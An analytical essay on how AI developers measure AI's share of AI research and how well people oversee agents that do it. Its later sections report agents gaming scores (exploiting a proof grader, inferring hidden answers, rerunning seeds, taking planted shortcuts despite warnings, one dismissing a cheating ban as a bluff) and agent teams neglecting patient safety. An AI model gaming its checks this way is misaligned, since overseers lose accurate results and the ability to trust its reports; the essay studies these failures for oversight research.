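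How much a fourfold gain would matter depends on how labour turns into progress. Anthropic has estimated that doubling its overall rate of progress through increased productivity would take a boost roughly ten times larger than the one it observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* is sceptical of that estimate. The author guesses that progress would double if researchers worked about five times as fast, so a real fourfold gain would be most of the way to doubling it. The survey could therefore mean that AI has changed the pace of research a great deal, or only a little if Anthropic's estimate is right.

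Anthropic also gives every new model the same speed test. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average. In April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

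This is probably the most reliable of the June figures, because it is scored by a clock and a program, but it is also the narrowest. Anthropic warns that the speedup depends on how much the starting code can be improved, and that nobody should expect the same gain in real training. People also decided in advance what to optimise and what would count as success.

### Whether Claude picks a better next step

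Research judgement is harder to test, because most decisions in a project have no known correct answer. Anthropic tried to test it using real sessions from January to March 2026, in which its researchers used Claude on open-ended problems such as working out why a training run kept crashing. It picked 129 moments when the researcher led the session off course for a while, showed various Claude models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model or the human had suggested the better step. Suggestions from Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, were judged better 51 per cent of the time, and those from Mythos Preview 64 per cent of the time.

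Anthropic had picked these moments because the human's choice left room for improvement, and many sensible alternatives will look good against a poor choice. The 64 per cent figure alone therefore doesn't show that Claude had better judgement than the researchers. In a footnote, Anthropic gives the result for 127 other moments, at which the researcher's next move was already strong. In those cases, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time.

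Anthropic ran the second set to check whether the judge was biased toward Claude's suggestions. The judge did not prefer them in both sets, as a biased judge would have.

Together, the two results also give a rough idea of how Claude would do over a whole project. Suppose researchers go astray in a fraction *q* of their decisions and choose well in the rest. Claude's suggestion would then be better in 0.64*q* + 0.20(1 − *q*) of all cases. This exceeds one half only if *q* is above about 0.68, so replacing all of the researchers' choices with Claude's would be worthwhile only if they went astray in more than two-thirds of their decisions. The calculation is crude, since many decisions are neither clearly bad nor clearly good, and the 20 per cent describes the models in general while the 64 per cent is for Mythos Preview alone. Even so, it gives a much less favourable impression of Claude than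 the 64 per cent does by itself.

A researcher who already suspects she is stuck would still do well to ask for a suggestion. But people often don't realise they have gone wrong until later, and the benefit of a second opinion depends on knowing when to follow it.

The judge also had information about how the human's choice had worked out, whereas nobody had tried Claude's suggestion. This probably made the human look worse in the first set and better in the second, so both figures may exaggerate the difference in judgement. The samples are also small, with a margin of error of about eight percentage points on the 64 per cent. The rise from 51 to 64 per cent is better evidence than either figure alone because both models were tested on the same moments, although chance could account for part of it. A random sample of decisions, with some of Claude's suggestions carried out, would provide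 much better evidence.

### The automation index

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* sets out three things to track: the share of AI research and development that AI performs, how well people oversee the agents, and how the company allocates its computing power. It came out days after Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for leading developers to coordinate a slowdown. Wheatley (2026) reports in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that the company wanted to narrow the gap between what frontier developers know and what the public knows.

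The Chinese technology news site IT之家 describes how the index works in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from its internal work records, Slack messages and other documents for July 2026. It arranged them in a hierarchy of 542 entries, 378 of which were the most detailed categories. Claude then studied how staff carried out each kind of task and how much of the work AI did, and a separate Claude evaluator assigned each kind one of Epoch AI's automation levels, AL0 to AL5.

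In August, Claude led about 26 per cent of the work, up from less than 1 per cent in February. It at least collaborated on more than 90 per cent of the work. It did none of the measured work fully autonomously.

In the index, "led" means AL4, at which a person still makes the request and supervises the work. The headline of KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* could suggest that Claude decides what a quarter of the research is about. A researcher who spends an afternoon going through an agent's results is supervising, and so, at least nominally, is one who approves them at a glance. The spectator argument depends on the difference between these two researchers, but their work would get the same grade in the index.

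The jump from under 1 per cent to 26 per cent in six months is also hard to interpret, because grades change in steps while ability improves gradually. If many tasks were just below AL4 in February, a modest improvement in the models could have moved a quarter of the work up to that grade at once. By August, roughly two-thirds of the work was at the "collaborates" grade, one step below AL4. The index could therefore rise steeply again without a comparable change in what the models can do. It could also stall if people have good reasons for keeping control of the remaining tasks.

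The sample comes from written records, and a conversation in which two executives decide what to train next may leave hardly any. Even if fully recorded, such decisions would count for little in the index. If all 378 categories had equal weight, for example, each would make up about a quarter of 1 per cent of the total. Claude could therefore lead nine-tenths of the work while people still chose every research goal, and if it took over choosing the goals, the index might barely move.

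Another concern is that Claude grades how much of the work Claude does. It might take agents' reports of their own work at face value or miss what people contributed away from the keyboard, and either would make the AI share look too high. It might also overlook small amounts of AI help that nobody wrote down. The ratings are subjective, but a single grader at least applies the scale consistently, as long as Anthropic doesn't change the grading model from month to month. People could check Claude's ratings by grading a few hundred of the tasks without seeing its answers.

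### Where the computing goes

Anthropic also measured how it divided its computing between AI development and safety research from 13 to 20 July 2026. That division bears on who directs the research in a way that counts of code do not, because computing is scarce and allocating it is one of the clearest ways executives set a direction.

A small share of the computing need not mean a small effort on safety, since Anthropic cautions, as IT之家 notes, that safety research usually needs less computing than training a frontier model. The split also covers only a week, so the start or end of a single large training run could change it. It depends, too, on what counts as safety research. A method that makes a model follow instructions more faithfully might reasonably be classified either way.

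For these reasons the split is more useful for following a company over time than for judging whether it does enough. Its one advantage over Anthropic's other figures is that an inspector might be able to confirm how many chips ran which jobs without relying on anyone's opinion of how much an agent contributed. Anthropic calls computing "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process", as Wheatley reports, and suggests that it could be an important lever in a future agreement on pacing.

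### OpenAI's agent workdays

OpenAI's best-known figure is 3.1 agent workdays for every human one. Popular AI (2026), in *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day*, points out that this measures how long agents run, in eight-hour days, and not discoveries, successful experiments or productivity. It therefore doesn't show that research goes three times as fast. Since 3.1 eight-hour days come to about 25 hours, the figure is equivalent to one agent running round the clock for each researcher at work. An agent that runs all night without making progress adds as much to it as one that finds a bug. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* concludes that the figure shows how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace.

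Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August interactive agents at Anthropic worked six hours for every hour worked by employees. This ratio includes employees outside research, and Anthropic and OpenAI may count an agent's hours differently, so it does not mean that Anthropic has automated twice as much as OpenAI.

In November OpenAI published an update, *The jagged frontier*, which focused more on where agents succeed and fail. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks of two to four hours without human help. They succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs, but failed at 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for inference (running a trained model). The heaviest users' agents cost up to $23,000 a day.

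Success rates are better evidence of delegation than hours, because an agent has to complete tasks to raise them. They also show that automation is uneven. Agents could monitor nearly every training run while engineers still wrote the core software, and an average over both kinds of work would not accurately describe either one.

### How well AI chooses experiments

Neither company's figures compare an AI system's choice of experiments with an expert's under equal conditions. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) made that comparison in *TasteVal*, working at P-Zero Research, outside the big developers. They split the work between two agents so that a model would get no credit for programming skill. The model under test, called the Researcher, describes experiments and interprets their results, but it cannot write or run the code. A second agent, the Coder, which is always Claude Opus 4.8, runs the experiments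 and reports back.

Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind. At least two of them attempted each of eight tasks, which included choosing training data for a language model and defending a model against hostile prompts. Like the models, the experts worked with the Coder and had a budget of 40 hours on one H100 chip. They could not use AI to design or interpret experiments. The best human attempt at each task became the standard.

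The score is the chip time the best expert needed to reach a given result, divided by the chip time the model needed. If the expert needed 40 hours and the model needed 20, the model scores 2. Claude Opus 5.5, the best of the 20 models tested, scored 2.3, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its runs cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts, including salaries. Since December 2025 the score of the leading models has doubled about every three months, compared with every fourteen months before that.

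The models' final results have improved much more slowly. When Jaffe and Sherburn ignored computing and measured only the quality of the end result, the models' score doubled every 14.6 months, with no significant acceleration. Models have quickly become more efficient at matching an expert's results, but their progress beyond that level has been steadier.

Jaffe and Sherburn also had a Claude model sort 540 of the models' submissions by originality. None of these, and none of about 1,600 further experiments from the most successful runs, counted as "invented", which required at least one structural component that does not exist in the literature. None of the human experts' submissions counted as invented either, so the result on tasks of this size does not show that AI cannot have new ideas. Of the experts' submissions, 72 per cent combined existing methods, 20 per cent tuned a known recipe,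 and 8 per cent changed a method's structure.

The experts were better than Claude Fable 5.1 at judging whether a result was due to chance. The strongest expert first measured how much scores varied between identical runs, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. This matters for oversight because people who read a summary of an agent's findings will usually assume that somebody has ruled out chance.

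The tasks were also easier than much real research because each had a quick and reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the score from two models on four of the tasks, the models' efficiency roughly halved, with Opus 5.0 falling from 1.12 to 0.54. The drop was not statistically significant with so few tasks, and the experts the models were compared with could see their scores. But one would expect such a drop if much of the models' skill lies in improving a score that someone else has chosen.

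Someone else chose all eight problems. Jaffe and Sherburn count picking problems worth solving as part of research taste, but do not measure it. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) came closer in *TASTE*, where they asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers on 60 per cent of the pairs. Guessing would give 50 per cent, and the researchers' own agreement was an estimated 77 per cent. With only 92 pairs, 60 per cent is not far above what luck could produce.

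The standard in that test was researchers' opinion, which could be wrong. TasteVal has a firmer standard because it compares each choice with what happened, but it could do so only because the problem and the score were already fixed. So there is good evidence that the best models can choose experiments as efficiently as experts once people have set the aim, but little evidence that the models can set the aim well.

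### What the figures leave out

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the research organisation GovAI, argues that the extent of automation is only part of what people need to know. It also calls for tracking the "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets. The paper defines oversight as someone understanding the research process and exercising informed control over it.

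Automation could widen this gap or narrow it. It gives people more work to check, and those who no longer handle the code may lose the knowledge they need to spot mistakes. But agents leave detailed logs, a company can monitor them continuously, which few human employees would accept, and researchers who spend less time on routine work could spend more on checking. Anthropic's index could rise in either case.

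Chan and colleagues propose a set of metrics and recommend using them together, since each has weaknesses. Some of them overlap with what the companies already publish. Staff surveys are on the list, as is the distribution of computing, and OpenAI now covers how its researchers allocate their time. Others would need new work:

- **High-stakes decisions:** how far a company uses AI to make them.
- **Permissions:** what its AI systems may do.
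- **Subversion incidents:** how often AI systems undermine the controls on them.
- **Oversight retrospectives:** how well past reviews caught the errors that AI introduced.
- **Capital share:** how much of the research budget goes on capital, such as computing, instead of people.

In the invented accounting case, the agent's change would probably have received a grade of AL4 on an index like Anthropic's, since the agent did most of the work and the engineer signed it off. That grade would not have indicated any trouble. To use the first metric on the list, the company would have had to decide whether editing the training recipe was a high-stakes decision. A retrospective would have involved reviewing the day's forty changes and counting the harmful ones that the engineer had let through. Chan and colleagues rate retrospectives as the most laborious of the oversight metrics they recommend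 to companies, which may be one reason why counts of code and hours came first.

They also recommend comparing how much AI speeds up safety research with how much it speeds up capabilities research. If AI made capability teams four times as productive and safety teams twice as productive, a survey of all staff would show a substantial gain even though the safety teams were falling behind.

OpenAI states that people set its research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. An outsider cannot confirm or refute this by counting tasks. They would have to follow particular decisions from start to finish and find out where the options came from, who rejected the alternatives and why.

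### Companies that measure themselves

Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (2026) objected that OpenAI had set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and published the grade itself. Much the same is true of Anthropic's index, and Anthropic also used its own product to do the grading.

Anthropic had reasons to want high figures. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani (2026) point out that the details of AI and its risks have come mainly from AI companies, and that Anthropic was then preparing to sell shares to the public. Investors may pay more for a company whose product can do research. Governments may take the call for a slowdown by Anthropic's chief executive more seriously if they believe AI is close to building its own successor.

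High figures also have a downside for Anthropic, because they invite regulation and raise the question of why the company carries on. Anthropic estimated that its staff's gains were nowhere near enough to double the pace of progress, and the Redwood author thinks this estimate is too reassuring. The company can therefore have reason to report either higher or lower figures, depending on what it is trying to show.

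Anthropic's self-interest is also a bigger worry for some figures than for others. Outsiders can build tests like the speed test, and TasteVal is independent evidence that models have become very good at improving a fixed score. But outsiders can't repeat the staff survey or regrade the 15,000 tasks without Anthropic's help. The company does publish results that weaken its case, such as the 20 per cent in the next-step test, but it put that figure in a footnote and the 64 per cent in the main text.

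Anthropic says it plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations, give them access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams, and have them monitor metrics like these. METR has already had unusual access to study whether AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Publishing the figures has made Anthropic more transparent but has not made it accountable for them in Bovens's sense, because it still decides which outsiders see the evidence behind them and how much of it they may publish.

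## Experiments in which people chose only the problem and the score

Someone who offers a prize for a longer-lasting battery can direct chemists without knowing any chemistry. People might direct AI research the same way, by naming a problem, deciding how to score the attempts and leaving the rest to agents. Several experiments in 2026 came close to this. In one, according to Anthropic, setting the direction was "the only meaningful role a human played".

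### A weak model teaching a stronger one

That experiment, published in April 2026, took up a problem that OpenAI had posed. Developers train models partly on people's ratings of their answers, which works as long as people can tell good answers from bad ones. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) asked what would happen once models did work too complex for people to rate. They had no such models to test, so they used a small model in place of the human raters. The small model labels a set of examples, often wrongly, and a larger model trains on those labels. The larger model might learn the small model's mistakes, or it might already be able to do the task well and need the labels only to indicate what the task is.

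Burns and colleagues measured success by the share of the performance gap that the larger model recovers:

gap recovered = (result − weak baseline) / (strong ceiling − weak baseline)

The weak baseline is the small model's own performance, and the strong ceiling is the larger model's performance after training on correct answers. Suppose the task is to predict which of two chatbot replies people preferred, and the baseline is 60 per cent accuracy and the ceiling 80 per cent. If the larger model trains on the small model's labels instead and reaches 65 per cent, it has recovered 5 of the 20 points between the baseline and the ceiling, which is a score of 0.25. A score of 1 would mean that the larger model did as well with the small model's labels as with correct answers.

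On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when its teacher was about as capable as GPT-2. It did much worse at predicting which replies people prefer.

Calculating the score requires correct answers, both to find the ceiling and to grade the result. If a model really surpassed human judgement, nobody would have those answers. The score can therefore be calculated only on the stand-in problem, and a method that scores well there still has to work on the real one.

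### Nine agents and two researchers

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent worked in its own isolated environment, with access to code for existing methods, a forum for sharing findings and a server that scored its attempts. The agents came up with the ideas, ran the experiments and decided what to try next.

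Two of the human authors had spent seven days tuning four earlier methods, and their best result recovered 23 per cent of the gap. The agents recovered 97 per cent in five days, working for a combined 800 hours at a cost of about $18,000.

The agents got a far better result than the two human researchers for roughly the same money. If the two worked eight-hour days, they spent 112 hours on the problem. In a follow-up study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) paid human researchers $150 an hour. At that rate, the two would have cost $16,800, not counting computing.

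The comparison somewhat favoured the agents. The researchers were tuning existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones and started with the researchers' code. The agents could also submit unlimited attempts and see the score each time. Wen and colleagues concede that this made the test set more like practice material than a final exam, so some of the 97 per cent may come from fitting that particular test.

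People contributed a little more than the problem and the score, because they gave each agent a different starting point, such as reweighting the training data or looking at the model's internal workings. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), agents without these hints soon settled on similar ideas and scored a little under 0.7, almost triple the human score. A few vague phrases from a person therefore seem to have closed more than a quarter of the gap. But the agents made much less progress when the researchers prescribed a fixed sequence of steps.

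Even the hints may already matter less. Chen and colleagues tested the later Opus 4.8 on different problems and collected ideas from 28 people with experience in AI safety research. Thirty runs that started from one of these ideas did about as well as thirty in which the agents chose their own direction. But all the agents had a survey of the published literature, so they still depended on older human ideas.

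### Whether the result held elsewhere

The agents had worked on a set of chat data. Wen and colleagues then tried the agents' two best methods on mathematics and coding. The best method recovered 94 per cent of the gap in mathematics and 47 per cent in coding. The second recovered 75 per cent in mathematics but lowered performance in coding.

The researchers also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. Performance rose by half a point, which could have been chance. They suspect their own implementation was partly responsible for the weak result, since they had tried only one simple way of reading the model's preferences. Anthropic's summary describes the method as the agents' most effective, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had scored 0.78, so the method that reached 0.97 may never have been tried in production.

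One failed trial is weak evidence against automated research in general. Still, people wanted a way to supervise powerful models, but they scored the gap between two small models on particular data. Wen and colleagues found that the agents' ideas tended to exploit features of those models and that data, which is a way of pursuing the score as people wrote it.

### How the agents gamed the score

Some attempts did not address the problem. On the mathematics data, an agent noticed that the most common answer to each question was usually right, so it had the strong model choose that answer and ignored the teacher. On the coding data, where the model had to judge whether a program was correct, agents ran the program instead. Others repeated the training with many random seeds and kept the luckiest result. Some worked out hidden answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching whether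 the score went up.

Wen and colleagues had tried to prevent this by keeping the correct answers out of the agents' environments and removing patterns that an agent might exploit. They still predicted none of these tricks, and when they patched the scoring system, the agents found new ones. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was drastic, at around ten submissions in hundreds of hours of work.

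The researchers caught and disqualified the offending entries. They could still follow the agents' methods, and they report that checking a method took far less time than inventing one would have. But the standard check of testing a method on unfamiliar data would not have been enough, because some of the shortcuts worked on that data too.

Running a program to see whether it works is normally good practice, but it counted as cheating here because the researchers wanted to learn about supervision and the score did not reflect that purpose.

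*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents take such shortcuts. Seven models were given three data-analysis tasks, each with a planted shortcut that raised the visible score but failed on hidden data. The models took the shortcut in 57.1 per cent of runs. A written warning against such shortcuts, included in half of the runs, lowered the rate by only about six points, to 54 per cent. Asking agents to comment on the validity of each experiment made no difference. Six of the seven models usually showed in their notes that they had recognised the problem.

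These figures do not show how often agents cheat in ordinary research, because every task contained bait and stronger models have since come out. In the runs without a warning, the agents arguably did what people asked, which was to raise the visible score. The runs with a warning are more worrying, because people had said what they wanted and the agents mostly pursued the score anyway.

### Writing a better score

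Chen and colleagues designed their score with these problems in mind. Their agents trained small models to correct ten failings, including deception, flattery and leaking private information. For each failing, the agents worked on three to five tests at once, and the score was the geometric mean of the improvements, so an agent could not win by neglecting one of the tests. If an agent closed 90 per cent of the gap on two tests and none of it on a third, an ordinary average would be 60 per cent, but the geometric mean would be zero.

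They also rejected any method that significantly worsened a model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions, and hid one further test from the agents. Each agent had to describe its method before seeing the result, and a second AI compared the description with the code.

The best methods improved performance on the hidden test for all ten failings. Monitoring found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 per cent, and none of these became a reported result. Most were harmless-looking reruns of an unchanged method in the hope of a higher score by chance. The monitor may have missed others because it ran on the same Claude model as the agents. Chen and colleagues note that the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

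In an early trial, they also had Claude Sonnet 5 write training data for an unfinished version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, its best attempt had closed 65 per cent of the safety gap, compared with 72 per cent for the version that Anthropic released. This is close to preparing a successor model, but the 65 per cent comes from the same automated audit on which the agent had been trying to improve the score.

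Chen and colleagues argue that such work is comparatively safe to automate, because an objective benchmark, rather than a fallible person, decides whether a fix works. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), of the UK's AI Security Institute, give a reason to doubt that this removes the difficulty in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*. They point out that nobody can safely put an advanced model in a position to do serious harm and watch what it does, so researchers have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests, and judge how much these reveal. They think human judgement on such questions is systematically flawed. They also expect agents' errors to be concentrated where reviewers are least likely to notice them, because training rewards work that reviewers approve of.

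People who use a benchmark still make this judgement, but they make it earlier, when they choose the benchmark. Chen and colleagues acknowledge a related limit: if a failing is too new or too rare for anyone to have written a test, agents have nothing to optimise. The invented accounting company faced this limit because it had a score for finishing accounts but none for stopping to ask about missing records. Better agents would only have dropped the inconvenient practice problems sooner.

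### A loophole that spread in 27 minutes

A score can also fail while agents are still working. *Import AI 472* (Clark, 2026) describes a simulated mathematics conference at which Google DeepMind gave 71 problems, ranging from simple exercises to open conjectures, to 100 agents running Gemini 3.1 Pro. The agents wrote their proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and a grading program accepted or rejected each submission. Agents could post on a public board, message one another and study every accepted proof in a shared library. Their instructions included a ban on cheating and a warning that the grader would detect it.

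In the first 57 minutes, the agents solved 37 problems properly. Then one of them found a weakness in the grading program that let it submit a trivial proof in place of a hard one. The fake proofs went into the library with the real ones, other agents copied the technique, and 27 minutes later the remaining 34 problems all counted as solved. This happened even though formal proof is among the hardest scores to cheat on.

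The researchers sorted the agents by how they had responded. Nine per cent cheated readily, 5 per cent hesitated and then joined in, 24 per cent refused and objected, and 62 per cent never noticed. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* explains that each problem closed permanently once any agent had submitted an accepted solution, so an honest agent could lose a problem it had nearly solved to a fake. The designers' instructions asked for honest proofs, but this rule rewarded speed, and some agents put speed ahead of honesty. One agent decided that the warning "now appears to be a bluff" because others had cheated without consequences.

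The objectors warned their peers, and one boycotted the event. Several filed reports that identified the flaw and proposed repairs. They could not dispute a proof or remove it from the library, so they sent their reports to the organisers' feedback channel. Nobody was monitoring the channel, and the researchers read the reports only afterwards.

One person reading the complaints at this conference could have stopped the run. The complaints were in plain English, so that person would not have needed to understand the mathematics, whereas the spectator argument assumes that people lose control because they cannot keep up with the work. A rule that paused the grader after several complaints might also have worked, although an agent that was losing fairly could have triggered it by complaining.

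The 24 per cent is only moderately reassuring, because at least one objector suspected that the event was a test of its honesty, and agents may be less scrupulous when they do not suspect a test. DeepMind's researchers doubt that fixing loopholes one by one will ever be enough. They propose giving agents ways to settle disputes and penalise cheats themselves, with channels that people can watch. Enforcement would then keep pace with the agents, but the agents would partly decide what counts as cheating.

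### When every agent minds its own part

The conference agents were competing, but agents that cooperate can also produce a result nobody wanted, even if none of them cheats. This happened in the sepsis experiment by Srinivasan and colleagues, in which teams of agents had to weigh patients' safety against cost.

The test set had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Meeting the safety goal required catching at least 27 of the 28 cases, which would cost at least $1,445 a patient on average. The budget of $1,000 a patient allowed treatment for at most 14 people, so at least half of those with sepsis would be sent home. The instructions said that a missed case was fatal. The people who set these goals had left the agents to decide how many deaths to accept for the sake of the budget.

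Teams made that decision differently from single agents running on the same model, usually to the patients' disadvantage. Srinivasan and colleagues attribute this largely to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each member of a group to leave a problem to the others. Each programmer had one part of the program to write and mostly kept to it. People usually want an agent to stick to its assigned task, but here it often meant that no agent looked after the whole program.

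Across the five models tested, the single agents' programs caught about 24 percentage points more of the sepsis cases than the teams' programs. The difference shrank to about 4 points when the researchers adjusted for whether any agent had tested the whole program, discovered harm and tried to fix it. These three behaviours therefore statistically explained 84 per cent of the difference. The Claude model that looked for these behaviours in the transcripts already knew how each run had turned out, which could have influenced what it found, even though it had to quote evidence for every label.

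Telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for the whole system's safety did not reliably help, and neither did requiring programmers to refer their concerns to the manager. Combining a safety lead with a written statement of what safety required did reliably help, whereas a lead alone worked well on only three of the five models. The lead and the statement seem to have worked in different ways. With a lead, agents tested more and repaired more of what they found. The statement barely affected testing, but appears to have made the agents more cautious in their own parts of the program.

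A company could not have predicted these results by testing one agent. On the sepsis task, the gap between teams and single agents was about 1 point for Sonnet 4.6 but 35 for Opus 4.6. Of the five models, Mythos Preview had the largest gap on that task and the smallest on the news recommender. The same people could give the same model the same aim and get a different balance between safety and cost, depending on how they divided the work.

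The safety lead was itself an agent, so appointing one did not put a person in charge. The appointment brought the team back to what a single agent would have done, which Srinivasan and colleagues take as the standard. A hospital might not agree with the single agent either. It could have settled much of the question by saying beforehand which goal to compromise on.

### How soon someone notices

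In these experiments, people's control over the work depended on how well the score matched what they wanted and how soon someone noticed when it didn't. Wen and colleagues discovered the tricks before anyone relied on the results, and each bad method had wasted only some computing time. At DeepMind's conference, the score became worthless in less than half an hour, and people learned why after the run had ended.

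Some experiments also rely on AI to detect cheating. In *PostTrainBench* (2026), people supply a model, a target benchmark and a ten-hour limit, and an agent decides how to train the model. An AI judge looks for cheating, and an agent it catches receives only the untrained model's score. If the judge misses the cheating, the inflated score stands, and a person who sees only the score has no reason to look further.

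At the accounting company, the score kept rising, and customers were the first to notice the problem. By then, other work might have depended on the faulty model. Someone could have found the problem much earlier by deciding in advance what would show that the score was failing. For instance, a person could have given each new version of the model a few accounts with missing records and read the answers, which would have taken about an hour.

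People can also avoid a faulty score by not setting one. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) gave groups of agents a field or topic, access to the literature and an instruction to make real, correct and useful progress, but no scientific ideas. Within weeks, the agents had produced notes, draft papers and formal proofs in five areas of optimisation theory and physical science. Gusev and Bernal Neira found no major scientific error in the part they checked, but they estimate that reviewing everything would take them months. Even a poor score would have ranked the results at once, but without one, people had to read them to find out which were worth having.

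## Reviewing more work than people can read

The spectator argument assumes that AI developers are ending up in the same position as Gusev and Bernal Neira, with agents producing more work every month while people's capacity to review it stays roughly the same. But companies can review work without having a person read all of it.

### Why review becomes the slow part

Suppose people spend eight months of a ten-month project writing code and two reviewing it. Agents then write the code ten times as fast, while people review at their old speed. Writing now takes 0.8 months and review still takes two, so by Amdahl's law the project goes about 3.6 times as fast. Review's share of the time rises from 20 to 71 per cent.

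Halving the team's review time would shorten the project more than making the agents another ten times faster. The project would take 1.8 months with the faster review, compared with about 2.1 months with the faster agents.

This example assumes the team builds the same thing as before, but teams with faster agents tend to build more. If a team produces eight times as much code and its reviewers work the same hours, they can read only an eighth of it with the same care as before. They could also read all of it, but a change that used to get an hour would get seven and a half minutes. If the team insists on reading everything with the same care before merging it, every year of work adds seven years of reading to the backlog.

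Anthropic's eightfold increase in merged code overstates the gain in productivity, but it is a better guide to how much reviewers have to read, since they must read the unnecessary lines too. Anthropic expects people to switch from writing code to reviewing it once Claude's code is as good as theirs. The company warns that if they cannot keep up, "human review will become the bottleneck to AI development".

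A bottleneck in human review would at least mean that people were still reading everything. It would be worse for human direction of the research if companies removed the bottleneck by reading less.

### Signs that people read less closely

In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) compared the public code of 224 organisations with AI projects in early 2024, before coding agents were in common use, and from late 2025 to mid-2026. By the later period, the typical regular contributor was submitting 183 per cent more code. Someone other than the author still reviewed about 80 per cent of changes with no sign of AI use, but reviewers' comments per thousand lines had fallen to 46 per cent of the earlier rate, and to 36 per cent for changes with signs of AI use.

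If reviewers had made the same number of comments while the code grew by 183 per cent, the rate would have fallen to about 35 per cent of its earlier level. The figures for comments and code growth cover somewhat different groups of contributors, so the match is only suggestive. Still, it is roughly what one would expect if people had as much time for review as before but more code to review.

Comments are an imperfect sign of reviewers' attention. Code written with AI may contain fewer of the small slips they used to point out, or automated reviewers may now point them out first. Public projects may also differ from the private code of a frontier developer.

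The evidence from inside the companies is mostly anecdotal. Bodkin and colleagues quote an OpenAI researcher, who goes by the pseudonym roon, as writing that staff had little choice but to ask one copy of a model to read another's output. Roon thought this was a recent change and that "even 1-1.5 generations ago people were reading the code".

People who are asked to approve every step may still not pay attention. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026), users of the company's coding agent approved 93 per cent of its requests for permission. Anthropic attributes this to approval fatigue, in which people stop looking closely at what they approve. The figure alone doesn't prove this, because most of the requests may have deserved approval. Anthropic's remedy was an automated classifier that decides which actions may go ahead. The Daily AI Digest's *D.A.D. Week In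 Review* (2026) reported that the company would make this the default for most subscribers from 14 August.

People may also get worse at reviewing as they do less of the work. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments in which developers learned a new programming library. Those who used AI understood the library less well and were worse at reading and debugging code.

### Whether anyone needs to read the code

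Programmers almost never read the machine code that a compiler produces from their programs, but they do not usually feel they have lost control of their software. Chan and colleagues use a similar comparison to explain how automation might improve oversight. Higher-level programming languages let people write more complex programs that still behave roughly as intended, because they can think about the program without thinking about every processor instruction.

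The comparison with compilers works well for some of what agents do. If a person specifies exactly what a function should return and tests it thoroughly, she may not need to read the agent's code. But a compiler uses rules that people have published and tested for years to translate a program whose logic a person has already worked out. An agent that receives only a goal has to make many of the decisions itself.

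The engineer in the invented accounting case could have learned from one sentence of a good summary which practice problems the agent had dropped. She did not need to read more code. People can therefore direct far more work than they can read, as long as whoever writes the summaries knows which decisions those people care about and reports them honestly.

### Having AI review AI

A company that can run more AI authors can also run more AI reviewers, so AI review can grow with the amount of work. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer now checks proposed changes to the codebase for bugs and security flaws. From its records, the company estimated that reviewing every change this way would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its chatbot site.

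Those bugs had got past Anthropic's checks at the time, so catching a third of them would have been a real improvement, though the other two-thirds would still have caused trouble. Anthropic also stresses how skilled the people who wrote that code are, and notes that Claude now catches mistakes they missed. This is evidence that Claude can find people's mistakes, but weaker evidence that it can find another Claude's, which matters more since Claude writes most of the code.

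Extra reviewers help more when they miss different things. Suppose one reviewer catches a third of all bugs. Three reviewers with unrelated weaknesses would together catch about 70 per cent, because each bug would have a (2/3)³, or about 30 per cent, chance of escaping all of them. Three reviewers that always miss the same bugs would still catch only a third, while doing three times the work. Copies of one model probably fall somewhere in between, because they learned from the same data but a company can give them different instructions or have each look for a different kind of fault.

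People share blind spots too, especially when they trained in the same field and work for the same company. Bodkin and colleagues accept AI review as a useful control, but think it can't replace human understanding unless someone makes a strong safety case (a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe). A defender of AI review could reply that nobody has made such a case for human review either. In practice, the alternative to an AI reviewer may be a person who has seven and a half minutes for each change.

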